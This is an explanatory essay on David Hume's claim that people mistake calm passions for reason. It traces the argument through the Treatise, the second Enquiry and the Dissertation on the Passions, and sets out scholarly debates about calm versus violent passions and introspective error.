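# Hume's claim that calm passions are mistaken for reason

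## Hume's thesis about reason and the experience that seems to refute it

David Hume (1711–1776), a philosopher of the Scottish Enlightenment, held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought every motive includes a passion, his word for desires, aversions and emotions of all kinds. Reason can show people how to get what they want, but it cannot make them want it. When people believe that reason has moved them, Hume thought, they have usually mistaken a quiet desire, or "calm passion", for reason.

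People commonly believe that reason can oppose passion. In *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, Hsueh Qu describes a student who reluctantly stays in to revise for a test instead of going to a party. She feels a desire to go to the party and none to revise, and as far as she can tell, reason keeps her at her desk. If she is right about her own mind, reason can oppose a passion, which Hume denies.

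### Hume and the *Treatise*

Hume was born in Edinburgh, entered the university there at eleven and left at fifteen. His family wanted him to become a lawyer, but he turned to philosophy. He suffered a nervous breakdown in 1729, and in 1734 he moved to La Flèche in France, where he began *A Treatise of Human Nature* at twenty-three (Hsueh Qu and Elizabeth Radcliffe, *David Hume*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Books 1 and 2, on the understanding and the passions, came out anonymously in 1739, and Book 3, on morals, followed in 1740.

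The *Treatise* disappointed Hume. He came to think he had published it too young, and in 1775 he had his publisher insert a notice asking readers to take only his later works as a statement of his philosophy. It therefore matters that his claim about calm passions, which he made in the *Treatise*, appears again in those later works.

Hume's argument about reason and action is in Book 2, Part 3, Section 3 of the *Treatise*. Scholars cite the work by book, part, section and paragraph, so T 2.3.3.8 is the eighth paragraph of that section.

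### Impressions, ideas, passions and the will

Hume calls everything present to the mind a perception, and he divides perceptions by how forcefully they strike the mind. He opens the *Treatise* with the section *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, where he calls the more forceful perceptions "impressions". These include sensations, passions and emotions as they first appear. "Ideas" are the fainter images of these that people use in thinking and reasoning. A sharp pain is an impression, and the memory of it is an idea. For Hume, a belief is an especially lively idea.

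For Hume, passions are impressions that arise in response to pleasure and pain, or to the thought of them. Qu and Radcliffe give the example of someone who pictures a long fall from a steep cliff and is overcome by fear. Hume uses "passion" much more broadly than we do now, to cover desire, aversion, hope, fear, joy, grief, pride and love, as well as instincts such as benevolence and kindness to children.

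The will is also an impression. In *Of liberty and necessity*, Hume defines it as only what we feel when we knowingly begin a new movement of the body or a new perception of the mind. Strictly speaking, he does not count it as a passion. He calls an act of will a volition, and before the section on reason he has already argued that every volition has a cause. In that section he therefore asks what causes volitions and whether reason can cause them.

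"Reason" needs the most care. In the strict sense, it is the faculty that judges truth and falsehood. Qu notes that reason at least has to do with producing beliefs, though scholars dispute almost everything else in Hume's account of it. People also say "reason" when they mean good sense or self-command, as in "he let reason guide him". Hume's thesis concerns the strict sense, and much of his reply to cases like the student's depends on the difference between these senses.

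### The combat of passion and reason

Hume begins *Of the influencing motives of the will* by noting that philosophers and ordinary people alike talk of a "combat of passion and reason". On this view, reason and passion compete to control a person's conduct, and virtue consists in following reason and resisting any opposing passion until it is subdued. Hume complains that philosophers have dwelt on the eternal and divine character of reason and the blindness and fickleness of passion, and have built most of moral philosophy on this contrast.

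The idea that reason and passion are in conflict is at least as old as Plato, who wrote in the *Republic* of a civil war in the soul and held that its rational part should rule. Wright (2009), in *Motivation*, takes Hume's more immediate target to be modern writers such as Samuel Clarke, a follower of Newton, who traced every vice to some unreasonable appetite or ungoverned passion at war with the law of the mind. Clarke was a rationalist who thought that reason could discover by itself what people ought to do and that it ought to govern them.

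Hume sets out to prove, against this tradition, that reason alone can never motivate any action of the will and that reason can never oppose passion in directing the will.

### Why reason alone cannot move the will

Reason in the strict sense works in two ways. In demonstration, we trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. In what Hume calls probability, we learn from experience how things in the world are connected, above all as causes and effects. Hume asks whether either can start an action.

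Hume argues that a proof cannot change conduct by itself, because demonstration deals with ideas and the will deals with realities. He grants that people constantly use mathematics in practical life. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts with someone because he wants a single figure that can stand in for all the separate items when he settles what he owes or buys goods. Arithmetic affects his conduct only by informing his judgment about causes and effects, so Hume turns next to causal reasoning.

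According to Hume, when we expect pleasure or pain from an object, we feel desire for it or aversion to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever would bring the object about or keep it away. We use reasoning to find out what those things are, and our actions change as our conclusions do. But reasoning only directs an impulse that was already there. In Qu's example, a person who likes sweet things learns that ice cream is sweet, and so comes to want some. Reasoning helped to produce the new desire, but only because the person already had a desire for sweet things. Without that earlier desire, the information would not affect what the person wants, since we cannot care that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both.

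This argument depends on having a complete list of what reason does. Someone who thinks reason can also recognize an end as worth pursuing, and move a person by doing so, will answer that Hume has left out the one power in dispute. Qu and Radcliffe report a complaint of this sort from two modern critics, Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard, who find his conception of reason too narrow. But Hume does put some burden on them to find a case in which reason moves someone without guiding a desire they already had.

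### Why reason cannot oppose a passion

Hume derives the second claim from the first by a mechanical argument. Only a contrary impulse can stop or slow an impulse. If reason could supply that contrary impulse, it could also produce a volition when nothing opposed it. But Hume has already argued that reason cannot produce a volition. So reason cannot hold a passion back even for a moment, and whatever does so must be something else, which people only loosely call reason.

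Hume then writes the best-known sentence in the *Treatise*: "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Peter Millican, in *Hume*, warns against reading this as contempt for thinking. He points to *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), often called the second Enquiry, where Hume gives reason a large share in moral decisions because only reason can show which qualities are useful. But reason cannot make us prefer the useful to the harmful, so that preference has to come from feeling.

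Hume adds an argument that does not depend on the first claim. A thing can contradict truth or reason only by misrepresenting something, as a false belief does. A passion, he says, represents nothing. A man's anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall does, so there is nothing in anger for reason to contradict.

Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases, when someone fears or hopes for a thing that does not exist and when someone chooses means that will not achieve the end. In both, he says, the fault is in the judgment that accompanies the passion. Without a false judgment, no preference is contrary to reason, however odd. Hume's example is a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger. When there is a false judgment, correcting it ends the passion without a struggle. A person who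 longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once he is convinced that it is not.

Commentators have criticized this last argument, and Millican calls its logic unclear. Many readers have taken it to show that beliefs cannot cause actions, but Millican points out that Hume did not think this. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume says that beliefs influence the passions much as impressions do, and he makes the prospect of pleasure and pain the main driver of conduct. Millican thinks it no coincidence that Hume dropped the argument when he later rewrote Books 2 and 3. Qu and Radcliffe say he cut the other arguments too, though the *Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), his rewritten version of Book 2, keeps a compressed form of the first. It says that abstract relations excite curiosity but not volition, and that matters of fact which are neither good nor evil to us leave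 us indifferent. Hume seems to have kept believing the conclusion while becoming dissatisfied with some of his arguments for it.

Scholars still disagree about how far the thesis covers beliefs. On the traditional reading, a belief never motivates without a separate desire. Others reply that, for Hume, the expectation of pleasure is itself a belief and can produce a passion. The student is a difficulty for both readings, since both require a passion and she notices none for revising.

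### What the student shows

She revised, so something moved her. By her own account it was not a desire, which leaves reason. She also wanted to go to the party but did not go, so something held that desire back, and by her account this was also reason. Hume's mechanical principle is that only a contrary impulse can check an impulse. If reason checked hers, then reason has an impulse of its own, which Hume denies.

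Hume's fruit example does not help him here. The man who stops longing for the fruit has discovered a mistake, but the student has made none. The party may be as good as she expects, and she still wants to be there while she reads, so something has outweighed her desire without correcting it.

A follower of Hume might say that the student revises only as a means to an end she already has, such as passing the test, and that reason has shown her the way to it. That is a fair description of much studying. But the same difficulty then arises about passing, because she would have to want to pass, and she may find no more feeling about that than about revising, only the thought that she ought to.

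Hume cannot dismiss the student's report as mere introspection. The subtitle of the *Treatise* promises the "experimental method", by which he meant observation of human life, and Qu stresses that the case against reason rests on evidence of this kind, such as everyday examples like the merchant's and what people find when they attend to their own motives. The student has attended to hers and reports the opposite, and anyone who has got up early to do a dull job could say much the same.

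Hume replies that a calm passion keeps her at her desk. Such a passion moves the will while causing little felt emotion. Because it feels much like reasoning, she mistakes it for reason.

A rationalist will suspect him of adding the unnoticed desire ad hoc, to save the thesis from an awkward case. It was at any rate no passing remark, for he gave the reply, in varying words, over eighteen years:

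- **T 2.3.3.8 (1739).** The main statement comes directly after the arguments above. Hume says that people who judge by first appearances confuse certain calm desires with the determinations of reason.
- **T 2.3.8.13 (1739).** Summing up his account of the will, he says that what we commonly mean by "reason" is affections of the same kind as the passions, which operate more calmly.
- **T 3.3.1.18 (1740).** In Book 3, Hume is explaining why people say that reason demands impartiality even when their hearts do not follow. The reason that can oppose passion, he recalls, is "a general calm determination of the passions", founded on some distant view or reflection.
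- **The second Enquiry, 6.15 (1751).** The reply returns in a passage on strength of character. Hume describes a man of determined temper whom neither pleasure nor pain can turn from his general resolutions, and who keeps his distant pursuits in view.
- ***Dissertation on the Passions*, section 5 (1757).** Hume here separates reason "in a strict sense" from reason in the popular sense, which he identifies with a general and calm passion. We say that a man works hard at his profession from reason, and what moves him is a calm desire for riches. Another man keeps to justice "from reason", and his motive is a calm regard for the public good, or for his character in his own eyes and other people's.

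## What Hume means by a calm passion

Hume uses "calm" to describe how a passion feels. A barely felt passion may still strongly influence what a person does, so a calm desire could keep a student at her desk while her friends are at a party. Hume distinguishes calm from violent passions in two places in Book 2 of the *Treatise*, and he does so differently in each.

### Kinds of feeling and single episodes

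In *Division of the Subject*, the opening section of Book 2, Hume begins by sorting whole kinds of feeling into calm and violent. He counts the sense of beauty and ugliness in actions, compositions and physical objects as calm, and love and hatred, grief and joy, pride and humility as violent. He admits that the division is "far from being exact", since poetry and music can send people into raptures, while a passion may fade into something so soft that they hardly perceive it. He adopts it anyway because passions are usually more violent than the sense of beauty and ugliness, and because this common division gives him a convenient order of topics.

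Hume also calls the division "vulgar and specious". Garrett explains in *Hume's Geography of Feeling in A Treatise of Human Nature* that for Hume "vulgar" meant only common, and "specious" meant attractive at first sight but easy to take for more than it is, so the phrase is less contemptuous than it sounds. The division does not mean that every episode of a passion must be violent.

Much later in Book 2, when Hume discusses reason and the will, he applies the words "calm" and "violent" to particular episodes of passion. He speaks of calm desires that are "real passions", which is puzzling if passions are the violent feelings. Garrett's solution is that a feeling counts as a passion if it belongs to a kind that is usually violent. Desire is such a kind, so a calm desire is still a passion.

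Merivale (2014), in *An Enquiry Concerning the Passions*, prefers to say that Hume drew two separate distinctions, because every example of the later one, calm or violent, counts as violent under the earlier one. His view is close to Garrett's, since both think Hume classified by felt intensity each time. Hume's answer about the student depends on the later use of "calm", in which a real passion may be quiet on a given occasion.

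### What a calm passion lacks

Hume says that calm passions "produce little emotion", although he also calls the passions themselves emotions. Garrett traces this to a change in the word's meaning. "Emotion" first meant agitation of the mind and later came to mean a feeling such as grief or hope, and Hume uses it in both senses. So a calm passion is a feeling that causes little agitation.

Hume thought this agitation came at least partly from the animal spirits, the fine fluid that physiologists of his time believed ran through the brain and nerves. On Garrett's reading, the agitation is a separate impression from the passion that causes it, though the two can blend. Hume compares impressions to colours, which can mix so completely that neither remains distinct. Anger with a great deal of agitation will then feel different from anger with hardly any, but the two will resemble each other because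 both contain anger.

Louis Loeb takes "calm" to mean settled and stable, and "violent" to mean volatile. Chamberlain rejects this in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*. He agrees that calm passions are steadier than violent ones, but points out that Hume describes calm passions by their lack of emotion, as desires "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". Chamberlain seems to be right, because Hume remarks that a passion which has become a settled principle of action commonly stops producing any agitation, and the remark would be pointless if "calm" simply meant settled.

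### Calm and weak, violent and strong

Hume's remark about settled passions comes from *Of the causes of the violent passions*, the section after his case against reason. He says there that passions do not influence the will in proportion to their violence. Once a passion has made everything else give way through habit and its own force, it directs a person's conduct without the opposition that stirs up a momentary gust of feeling. He therefore distinguishes a calm passion from a weak one, and a violent passion from a strong one.

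A woman who has wanted for twenty years to own her farm outright gets up at five and turns down holidays, but seldom feels anything she would call longing. Her passion is calm and strong. Hume's own example of a violent passion is the resentment of a man who has just been injured and wants the offender punished, whether or not he would gain anything by it. If he hits the offender, his passion is violent and strong. A student's desire to go to a party may be violent and weak, if it nags at her all evening and she stays in anyway. Hume thinks people often act against a violent passion in pursuing their interests and plans.

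A calm and weak passion is easy to miss, because it neither disturbs people nor moves them to act. Hume comes close to describing one in a story from Greek history. Themistocles told the Athenians that he had a plan that would greatly benefit the city, but that revealing it would ruin the plan. They told him to confide in Aristides, whose judgment they trusted. The plan was to burn the fleet of the other Greek states in a neighbouring port, making Athens master of the sea. Aristides reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust, and the assembly unanimously rejected the plan.

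The historian Charles Rollin thought this one of the most remarkable episodes in ancient history, since a whole people, rather than a few philosophers, had put justice before interest. Hume found it less remarkable, because the Athenians knew of the benefit only as "advantage" in general, which tempted them less violently than the details would have. They presumably wanted the advantage, but calmly, and not strongly enough to choose it over justice.

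In this story the desire is weak for much the same reason that it is calm, and Hume does treat violence and strength as related. He says that anyone who wants to push a man into doing something will usually do better to work on the man's violent passions than on his calm ones. In explaining what makes passions violent, he also writes more than once of a passion gaining "new force and violence", as though the two normally increased together. So he claims only that a calm passion can be stronger than a violent one. That is enough to account for the student, whose calm desire to pass has to be stronger that evening than her more violent desire to go out.

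### The two groups of calm desires

Hume names two kinds of calm desires when he answers people who think that reason has moved them. One is "certain instincts originally implanted in our natures", such as benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children. The other is the general appetite to good and aversion to evil, "consider'd merely as such".

Near the end of Book 2, Hume explains what he means by an instinct. Some passions come from a natural impulse that nobody can account for, and they produce pleasure and pain instead of arising from them. A father looks after his baby because he wants it to thrive, not because he has found by experience that babies are a source of pleasure. He is pleased when the baby thrives because he already wanted it to.

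This fits awkwardly with the rest of the *Treatise*, where Hume usually derives the passions from pleasure and pain. Merivale suspects that he added the passage about instincts late, after reading the sermons of Joseph Butler, an English clergyman who argued that we must first desire particular things to take pleasure in getting them. Garrett finds this plausible but notes that Millican has offered a different history. The appeal to instincts helps Hume answer the common objection that people often act for others without thinking of their own pleasure, because he can agree and still say that a passion moved them.

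Garrett argues from the punctuation of Hume's sentence that the general appetite to good is a desire, though commentators often treat it as one more instinct. It springs from a much broader instinct, the mind's tendency to seek good and avoid evil even when it only thinks of them. "Good" here means pleasure and the things that give it. To desire good "merely as such" is to want something only because it is good, with no more definite idea of what it will be like. Wanting an ice cream is a particular desire. Someone who saves money for no particular purpose, thinking only that she will be better off for having it, comes closer to the general appetite. Garrett's example is the Athenians' desire for an unknown advantage. Some critics suspect that such an abstract appetite is really practical reason under another name.

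Chamberlain generalizes from the story of the Athenians that only particular ideas cause violent passions, and that we feel only a calm passion when we think of a thing just as an example of some general type. This rule fits the general appetite to good very well but the instincts less well, because a mother's everyday kindness is calm even though she directs it at one particular child, whom she knows in great detail. Chamberlain could reply that familiarity stops people from noticing details, as with a painting that has hung in the hall for years. But Hume lists familiarity and distance among the things that calm a passion without saying that they all work this way.

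### Why resentment is on the list

Hume's calm desires are passions that can operate calmly, so he can include resentment among them and still make it his first example of a violent emotion in the next paragraph. He introduces the mistake about reason with the words "When any of these passions are calm", which implies that sometimes they are not, and he says that the violent emotions he goes on to describe are "of the same kind".

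Resentment can be calm. A man whose business partner cheated him ten years ago may feel no agitation when he hears the partner's name. But when the partner stands for the committee of their club, the man votes against him, and may sincerely believe that he was only comparing the candidates. The other instincts can also be calm or violent. Love of life makes people look both ways before crossing a road, and it becomes terror when a car is about to hit them. A parent may pack a child's lunch with hardly any feeling, and be frantic an hour later when they hear that the child has not arrived at school.

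As Garrett reads him, Hume distinguishes kinds of passion by how they feel. Hume says, for instance, that pride and humility are simple impressions, which nobody can define in words but everyone knows from having felt them. So if the man at the club feels almost nothing, it is not obvious what makes his motive resentment instead of prudence or a dislike of cheats. Garrett answers that a calm passion does have its own feeling, but that people notice it less and forget it more easily because it involves so little agitation. This answer assumes that people feel calm passions at all, which Hume's wording leaves open.

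### Hutcheson and Malebranche

Francis Hutcheson had distinguished the calm desire of good from the particular passions in *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728), eleven years before the *Treatise*, so Hume did not invent calm desires to defend his thesis. Like Hume, Hutcheson argued against the rationalists that no reason can move anyone to act without some earlier affection or desire.

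According to Hutcheson, a calm desire aims at good as we recognize it on reflection, while a particular passion aims at an object immediately present to the senses. He applies this distinction both to selfish desires and to "public" ones, which concern other people. The calm desire for one's own good differs from ambition, hunger, lust, revenge and anger, and the calm desire for the happiness of others differs from compassion or love for a particular person. Passions in his strict sense also include a confused sensation of pleasure or pain, accompanied by violent bodily movements, that fixes the mind on the matter at hand, sometimes so firmly that the person cannot deliberate.

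Some philosophers had defined desire as an uneasy sensation. Hutcheson replies that desire and uneasiness may occur together without being the same thing, as a cut and its pain do. He adds that some "sedate" men pursue their ends with as much constancy and vigour as anyone yet show little sign of unease. So he had already distinguished the strength of a desire from the disturbance it causes.

Hutcheson acknowledges a debt to Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest and philosopher whose main work appeared in the 1670s. As Merivale explains, Malebranche contrasts the passions with the "natural inclinations", which belong to the mind alone. The chief of these is a love of the good in general, which God continually imprints on us. The passions come from the mind's union with the body and direct us to what is good for the body. Since the Fall of Adam they have also drawn us away from God, so he thinks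 we must resist them and listen to reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to 17th and 18th Century Theories of Emotions*, a passion in his theory begins with a perception. The will then turns in some direction, accompanied by a sensation such as love or sadness. Next, the flow of blood and animal spirits changes, and the soul feels itself moved by them.

Without the bodily disturbance, this sequence leaves something like Hutcheson's calm desire. Hutcheson says that "after Malebranche" we may call desire, aversion, joy and sorrow "spiritual or pure Affections", since even a pure spirit could have them. But he thinks that only desire and aversion lead directly to action, and he finds it strange that Malebranche did not see how different this makes them from the rest.

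Hume keeps much of Hutcheson's account. His general appetite to good is very close to Hutcheson's calm desire of good, and he agrees that a desire may be strong without being turbulent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions* credits Hutcheson with the calm/violent distinction, and adds that Hume at first used it in a new way, to distinguish types of passion.

Hume's larger change is to let the same passion be calm or violent. Hutcheson went some way towards this by allowing that a sedate man and an excitable man might desire the same thing equally. But his main division is between desires for different things, and he tends to keep the word "passion" for the turbulent ones, so "calm passion" would have been an odd phrase for him. He always counts revenge and anger as turbulent. He even says that we never desire another person's misery for its own sake unless passion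 has carried us away, though we may calmly want compensation or safety from further injury. Hume's calm resentment, a quiet wish that someone should suffer, is the sort of desire that Hutcheson thought impossible.

Hume also drops the moral ranking. Malebranche holds that the inclinations come from God and that the passions now mostly lead us astray. Hutcheson holds that our moral sense approves most when a calm benevolence towards everyone governs our other affections. Hume admires people whose calm passions usually prevail over their violent ones, but he says both kinds pursue good and avoid evil, and his account allows a calm passion to be greedy or cruel.

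### Is moral approval a calm passion?

Hume doesn't list moral approval in either of his two groups. But at the opening of Book 2 he counts the sense of beauty and ugliness "in action" as calm, and most readers take this to include our approval of good character and disapproval of bad. Commentators have disagreed for decades about whether these feelings are passions.

Páll Árdal classed moral approval with the indirect passions, such as love and pride, which arise from pleasure or pain together with some further relation to a person. Norman Kemp Smith had earlier placed it among the direct passions, such as desire and fear. Loeb denied that it is a passion at all. Merivale agrees with Loeb, on the grounds that passions are partial to particular people, while moral approval is supposed to come from an impartial point of view. Garrett also puts it in a separate class, the "sentiments of taste",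 because it belongs to a kind of feeling that is usually calm.

Chamberlain thinks that moral approval is a calm passion, specifically a calm form of love. Hume does call approval "nothing but a fainter and more imperceptible love". On Chamberlain's account, if I think of someone's generosity simply as an instance of generosity, I feel the calm passion, approval. If I think of it as this particular person's wish to help, I am likely to feel the violent one, ordinary love. A calm passion and a violent one can exist side by side, so I can approve of a kind act by a man I hate.

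Åsa Carlson objects that we love people but approve of their characters and motives. Chamberlain replies that Hume often writes of blaming or esteeming a person for a motive, so approving of a trait also means approving of the person who has it.

Hume's remarks about buildings support Chamberlain only in part. A building that looks clumsy and about to fall displeases us even when we know it is solid. Hume calls this displeasure a kind of fear, though not the fear we would feel under a wall we thought unsafe. The two emotions are "of a like species", he says, "but their feeling is different". Chamberlain can attribute the difference to agitation. But if Garrett is right that Hume sorts passions by how they feel, a difference in feeling may be enough to make approval different from love.

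Whether moral approval is a passion affects how much Hume's reply can explain. Suppose a woman keeps an inconvenient promise because she thinks it right. If Chamberlain is correct, her approval of honesty is a calm passion. If Loeb is correct, it is a calm feeling but not a passion, and Hume still has to identify the passion that moved her. Even Chamberlain's reading may leave a gap, because Hume says that love moves people only by producing a desire for the loved person's happiness. If approval works the same way, she probably kept the promise out of benevolence.

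## How a calm passion is taken for reason

The woman who kept her inconvenient promise would probably say that it was the right thing to do, or that she had thought it over and seen that she ought to. She would probably not attribute it to benevolence. Hume thinks such people sincerely believe that reason moved them, and he explains why in one paragraph of the *Treatise* (T 2.3.3.8).

### The steps of the mistake

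Hume begins by claiming that anyone who does not look with "a strict philosophic eye" tends to suppose that two acts of the mind are the same if they feel the same. Reasoning, such as adding up a bill, usually involves little feeling. Hume says it gives hardly any pleasure or uneasiness, except in the loftier inquiries of philosophy and the "frivolous subtilties of the schools".

Some desires, like reasoning, cause very little emotion. A person who sorts her mental states by how they feel will therefore class such a desire with her judgments, and infer that it comes from the faculty that judges truth and falsehood. She is then wrong about both what her motive is and where it comes from. Her belief about its source conflicts with Hume's thesis because it implies that reason can move people by itself.

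The student who stays in to revise does a good deal of reasoning that evening. She counts the chapters left and works out how long each will take. Neither this reasoning nor her desire to pass stirs her, but she does feel the wish to be at the party. When she asks herself what kept her at her desk, she knows that she was reasoning, so she takes her equally calm desire to pass for reason too.

Resemblance alone does not explain why people mistake calm desires for reasoning but not reasoning for desire. If the two were confused only because they feel alike, both mistakes should be about equally common, yet nobody mistakes long division for a passion. Hume does not raise the point, but his summary at T 2.3.8.13 suggests an answer. He says there that people commonly use "passion" to mean a violent and noticeable emotion. A calm desire does not fit that idea but does fit their idea of reason,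 while long division fits only their idea of reason.

### The diligent man and the just man

In the *Dissertation on the Passions*, Hume applies this claim to a man who works hard at his profession "from reason". Suppose he imports wine. He spends the day comparing prices, chasing debts and choosing between ships, and if a friend asks why he works so hard, he answers with more reasoning, that trade is good now but may not be in ten years. All of this may be true, but it only shows him how to get rich and stay rich. Someone who did not care about money could agree with all of it and still not work. The importer works because of a calm desire for riches, which he has had for so long that he no longer notices it.

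Hume adds that the things we say we pursue or avoid "from reason" become objects of passion when they come near. A distant evil, for example, fills us with horror and fear once it is close. The importer keeps some money back in case his business fails one day, and he calls this prudence. If his creditors are coming on Tuesday and he cannot pay them, he lies awake. He wants to avoid ruin in both cases. It seems simpler to suppose that he had one aversion all along, which became violent, than that reason protected him for ten years and fear took over in the last week. A rationalist can reply that reason kept him careful throughout and fear joined it at the end, but then has to explain two motives where Hume has one.

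Hume's other example, the man who keeps to justice "from reason", is a harder case because Hume offers two quite different motives for him, a regard for the public good and a regard for his own character. A customer who returns an overpayment that the shopkeeper would never have missed may care about honest dealing in general, or he may dislike the thought of being a cheat. If both feelings are calm, he may be unable to tell which moved him.

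The importer would probably admit, if pressed, that he likes money. The customer may reject both of Hume's descriptions and insist that he gave the money back because it was not his, and that he was not thinking about the public or about himself. Hume can say that this is just how it would seem to someone with a calm motive, but nothing in the *Dissertation*'s short paragraph would persuade the customer.

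### The false feeling of free will

Hume used an explanation of this kind a few pages earlier in the *Treatise*, at T 2.3.2.2, to account for the belief that nothing causes our choices. He calls this imagined freedom "the liberty of indifference" and thinks it does not exist, but he admits that people seem to feel it.

Hume places the necessity of an action in the thought of an observer, whose knowledge of the circumstances makes him infer the action. When nothing makes him infer it, he feels "a certain looseness" in passing from the idea of the circumstances to the idea of the action. We seldom feel this looseness when we think about what people do. If we know that a man is a miser, we expect him to refuse us a loan. But we often feel something like it when we act ourselves. Hume says people readily mistake similar things for each other, so they treat this feeling as proof that nothing determined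 their actions.

When people are told that they are not free, they test the claim. A man lifts his left hand, says he could have lifted the right, and then lifts the right. He feels his will move easily either way. Hume replies that the man acted from a desire to show his freedom, and that a spectator can usually infer what we do from our motives and character.

In both cases the feeling is real, but people draw the wrong conclusion from it. The man with his hand up does not notice what determines his choice, and he thinks he has observed that nothing does. The student does not notice her desire to revise and reports that she has none. Hume trusts outside evidence in both cases. A spectator can predict the man's choice, and calm passions are "more known by their effects" than by how they feel.

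The comparison makes Hume's appeal to a mistake about reason seem less ad hoc, but it does not prove that people make the mistake. Hume first argued at length, from the regularity of human conduct, that choices have causes, and then explained why people feel otherwise. A rationalist can accept that argument and say that reason is one of the causes.

### Misreading the mind and misusing a word

Hume describes the mistake in different ways. In T 2.3.3.8, people are wrong about their own minds, because they suppose that the faculty of judging truth produced a desire they have. In the second Enquiry, at 6.15, he blames their language. When we consider things in general, he says, our affections form rules of conduct and rank some objects above others. Our calm passions make these decisions, but "by a natural abuse of terms" we say that pure reason and reflection make them. In the *Dissertation*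 he does not call this usage an abuse, since "reason" has a popular sense in which it means a calm passion.

On either version, Hume needs a calm passion to be present when people say that reason moved them. If people are only misnaming the passion, all he needs to add is a fact about how they talk. The importer may know that he is after money and still say that he works hard "from reason", just as people who know that the earth turns still say that the sun has set. If introspection misleads people, the importer must have a false belief about his own motive, and Hume must explain how he came to have it.

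It is easier to show that people use the word "reason" loosely than that they misread their own minds, but pointing out loose usage answers fewer objections. When the student says that reason kept her at her desk, Hume can reply that she is using the word in its popular sense. But if she has read the *Treatise* and means the strict sense, she is claiming that she judged she ought to revise and that this judgment made her sit down. Hume then has to say that she is wrong about what happened in her own mind. He has to say the same to Clarke and the other rationalists, who chose their words with care.

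At T 2.3.8.13, Hume says in one sentence that by "reason" we mean affections that operate calmly, and that their calmness misleads us into regarding them as conclusions of our intellectual faculties. These claims are compatible, even though the first implies that people who say reason moved them are right, because people can apply a word to something and still be wrong about what it is. Sailors who called whales fish were talking about whales but had a false belief about what kind of animal a whale is.

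Klein and Matson (2015), in *David Hume on Reason as a Passion*, survey Hume's remarks on reason and calm passions across his works. They conclude that after the *Treatise* he largely gave up the contrast between reason and passion and treated reason as a sort of passion. They give weight to his request that readers ignore the *Treatise*. If they are right, the later Hume no longer has much of a mistake to explain, because a calm passion would be reason.

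The *Dissertation* counts against Klein and Matson, because it restates Hume's thesis about reason "in a strict sense" before it discusses the diligent man. They quote this passage and reply that Hume does not typically use the word "reason" strictly. But his thesis was always about reason in the strict sense. He had also kept the contrast between reason and feeling in the second *Enquiry*, where he presents the case for basing morals on feeling and says that truth by itself gets only "the cool assent of the understanding".

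### How can anyone mistake a feeling?

Hume's claim that people mistake calm passions for reason is awkward for him, because elsewhere he seems to say that nobody can be mistaken about their own mind. In *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, a section of Book 1, he argues that the senses alone cannot convince us that objects exist outside our minds. As part of the argument, he says that we know all the mind's actions and sensations by consciousness, so they "must necessarily appear in every particular what they are, and be what they appear". He expressly includes the passions. A calm passion should therefore appear to be a passion, and the student should not be able to take it for anything else. Barry Stroud, in *Hume* (1977), thought that Hume had contradicted himself.

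Qu, in *Hume on Mental Transparency*, replies that Hume cannot have meant that we are never wrong about anything in our own minds, since he describes people making such mistakes all the time. Habitual liars come to mistake their inventions for memories. People with a fever mistake ideas for impressions. Someone who wants 999 pounds may think he wants a thousand, because he cannot feel the difference.

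James Baillie hints that Hume's rule holds only for people who examine their perceptions carefully. This fits Hume's remark about the "strict philosophic eye", since the student could then be wrong only because she had not looked hard enough. Qu objects that Hume calls such mistakes impossible, whereas care only makes them less likely. Hume also thinks no amount of care would let us count the smallest visible points that make up an image.

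Qu concludes that the only thing we cannot be wrong about is the raw feel of a perception while we are having it. Feeling an ache is the same as having it, so there is no room for error. A belief about the ache is a separate perception, and Hume holds that any perception could exist without any other, so the belief may not match the ache. On this view, the student feels her calm desire exactly as it is but wrongly classifies it as reasoning. Similarly, an untrained listener can hear a note exactly as it sounds and call it F when it is F sharp.

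Hume's words give this reading some support. He says that when we wonder whether our sensations are outside objects or only impressions, the difficulty concerns "their relations and situation" and not their nature. He also says that all impressions appear openly "as impressions or perceptions", which is a weaker claim than that each appears as the particular kind it is. As Qu points out, Hume says in the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that the operations of the mind seem "involved in obscurity" when we reflect on them, although nothing is more intimately present to us.

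The mistake is still puzzling because a calm passion is an impression, a conclusion of reason is a lively idea, and impressions differ from ideas in felt force. If the student feels her desire exactly as it is, she feels how forceful it is, so she might be expected to recognize it as an impression. Qu answers that people can feel a certain degree of liveliness and still misjudge how it compares with another, as they do with the 999 pounds. That is believable only if the two degrees are close, so a calm passion has to be faint enough to feel much like a belief.

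Paxman (2015), in *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul*, takes up the same conflict by asking what "calm" means. She argues that people feel both calm and violent passions, but that only violent ones disrupt our natural or habitual ways of thinking. Her doctoral thesis, *Feeling, Impulse and Changeability*, draws a distinction much like Garrett's, between a fully established passion and the passing emotions that may accompany it.

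A jealous man who tries to read a contract keeps losing his place, but the student's desire to pass does not interrupt her reading. Paxman's account makes it easy to see why she would regard the desire as part of her ordinary thinking. Hume partly supports Paxman when he says that calm passions "cause no disorder in the soul". But he also says that people confuse them with reason because their sensations are "not evidently different", so the feeling must matter too. Paxman's explanation and Qu's are fairly compatible. Because nothing interrupts the student's thoughts, she has no occasion to examine her motive, and if she does examine it, she finds a feeling that she can easily mistake for reason.

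### Do people feel calm passions at all?

Some commentators think the student has no feeling to misclassify. As Qu reports them, Stroud holds that we can detect calm passions only by their supposed effects, and Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), reads Hume as saying that they have no felt quality. Daniel Shaw (1989) also thinks that nobody feels calm passions, and he concludes that they are dispositions to have certain desires if one thought about the relevant objects. On Shaw's view, the student need not have a desire to pass while she is reading, as long as she would have one if she thought about failing.

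This would explain why she sincerely reports no desire, and some of Hume's remarks encourage this reading. Besides remarking that we know calm passions more by their effects, he says in the *Dissertation* that they move the will "without exciting any sensible emotion". At the start of Book 2 of the *Treatise*, he even calls passions that have faded "in a manner, imperceptible".

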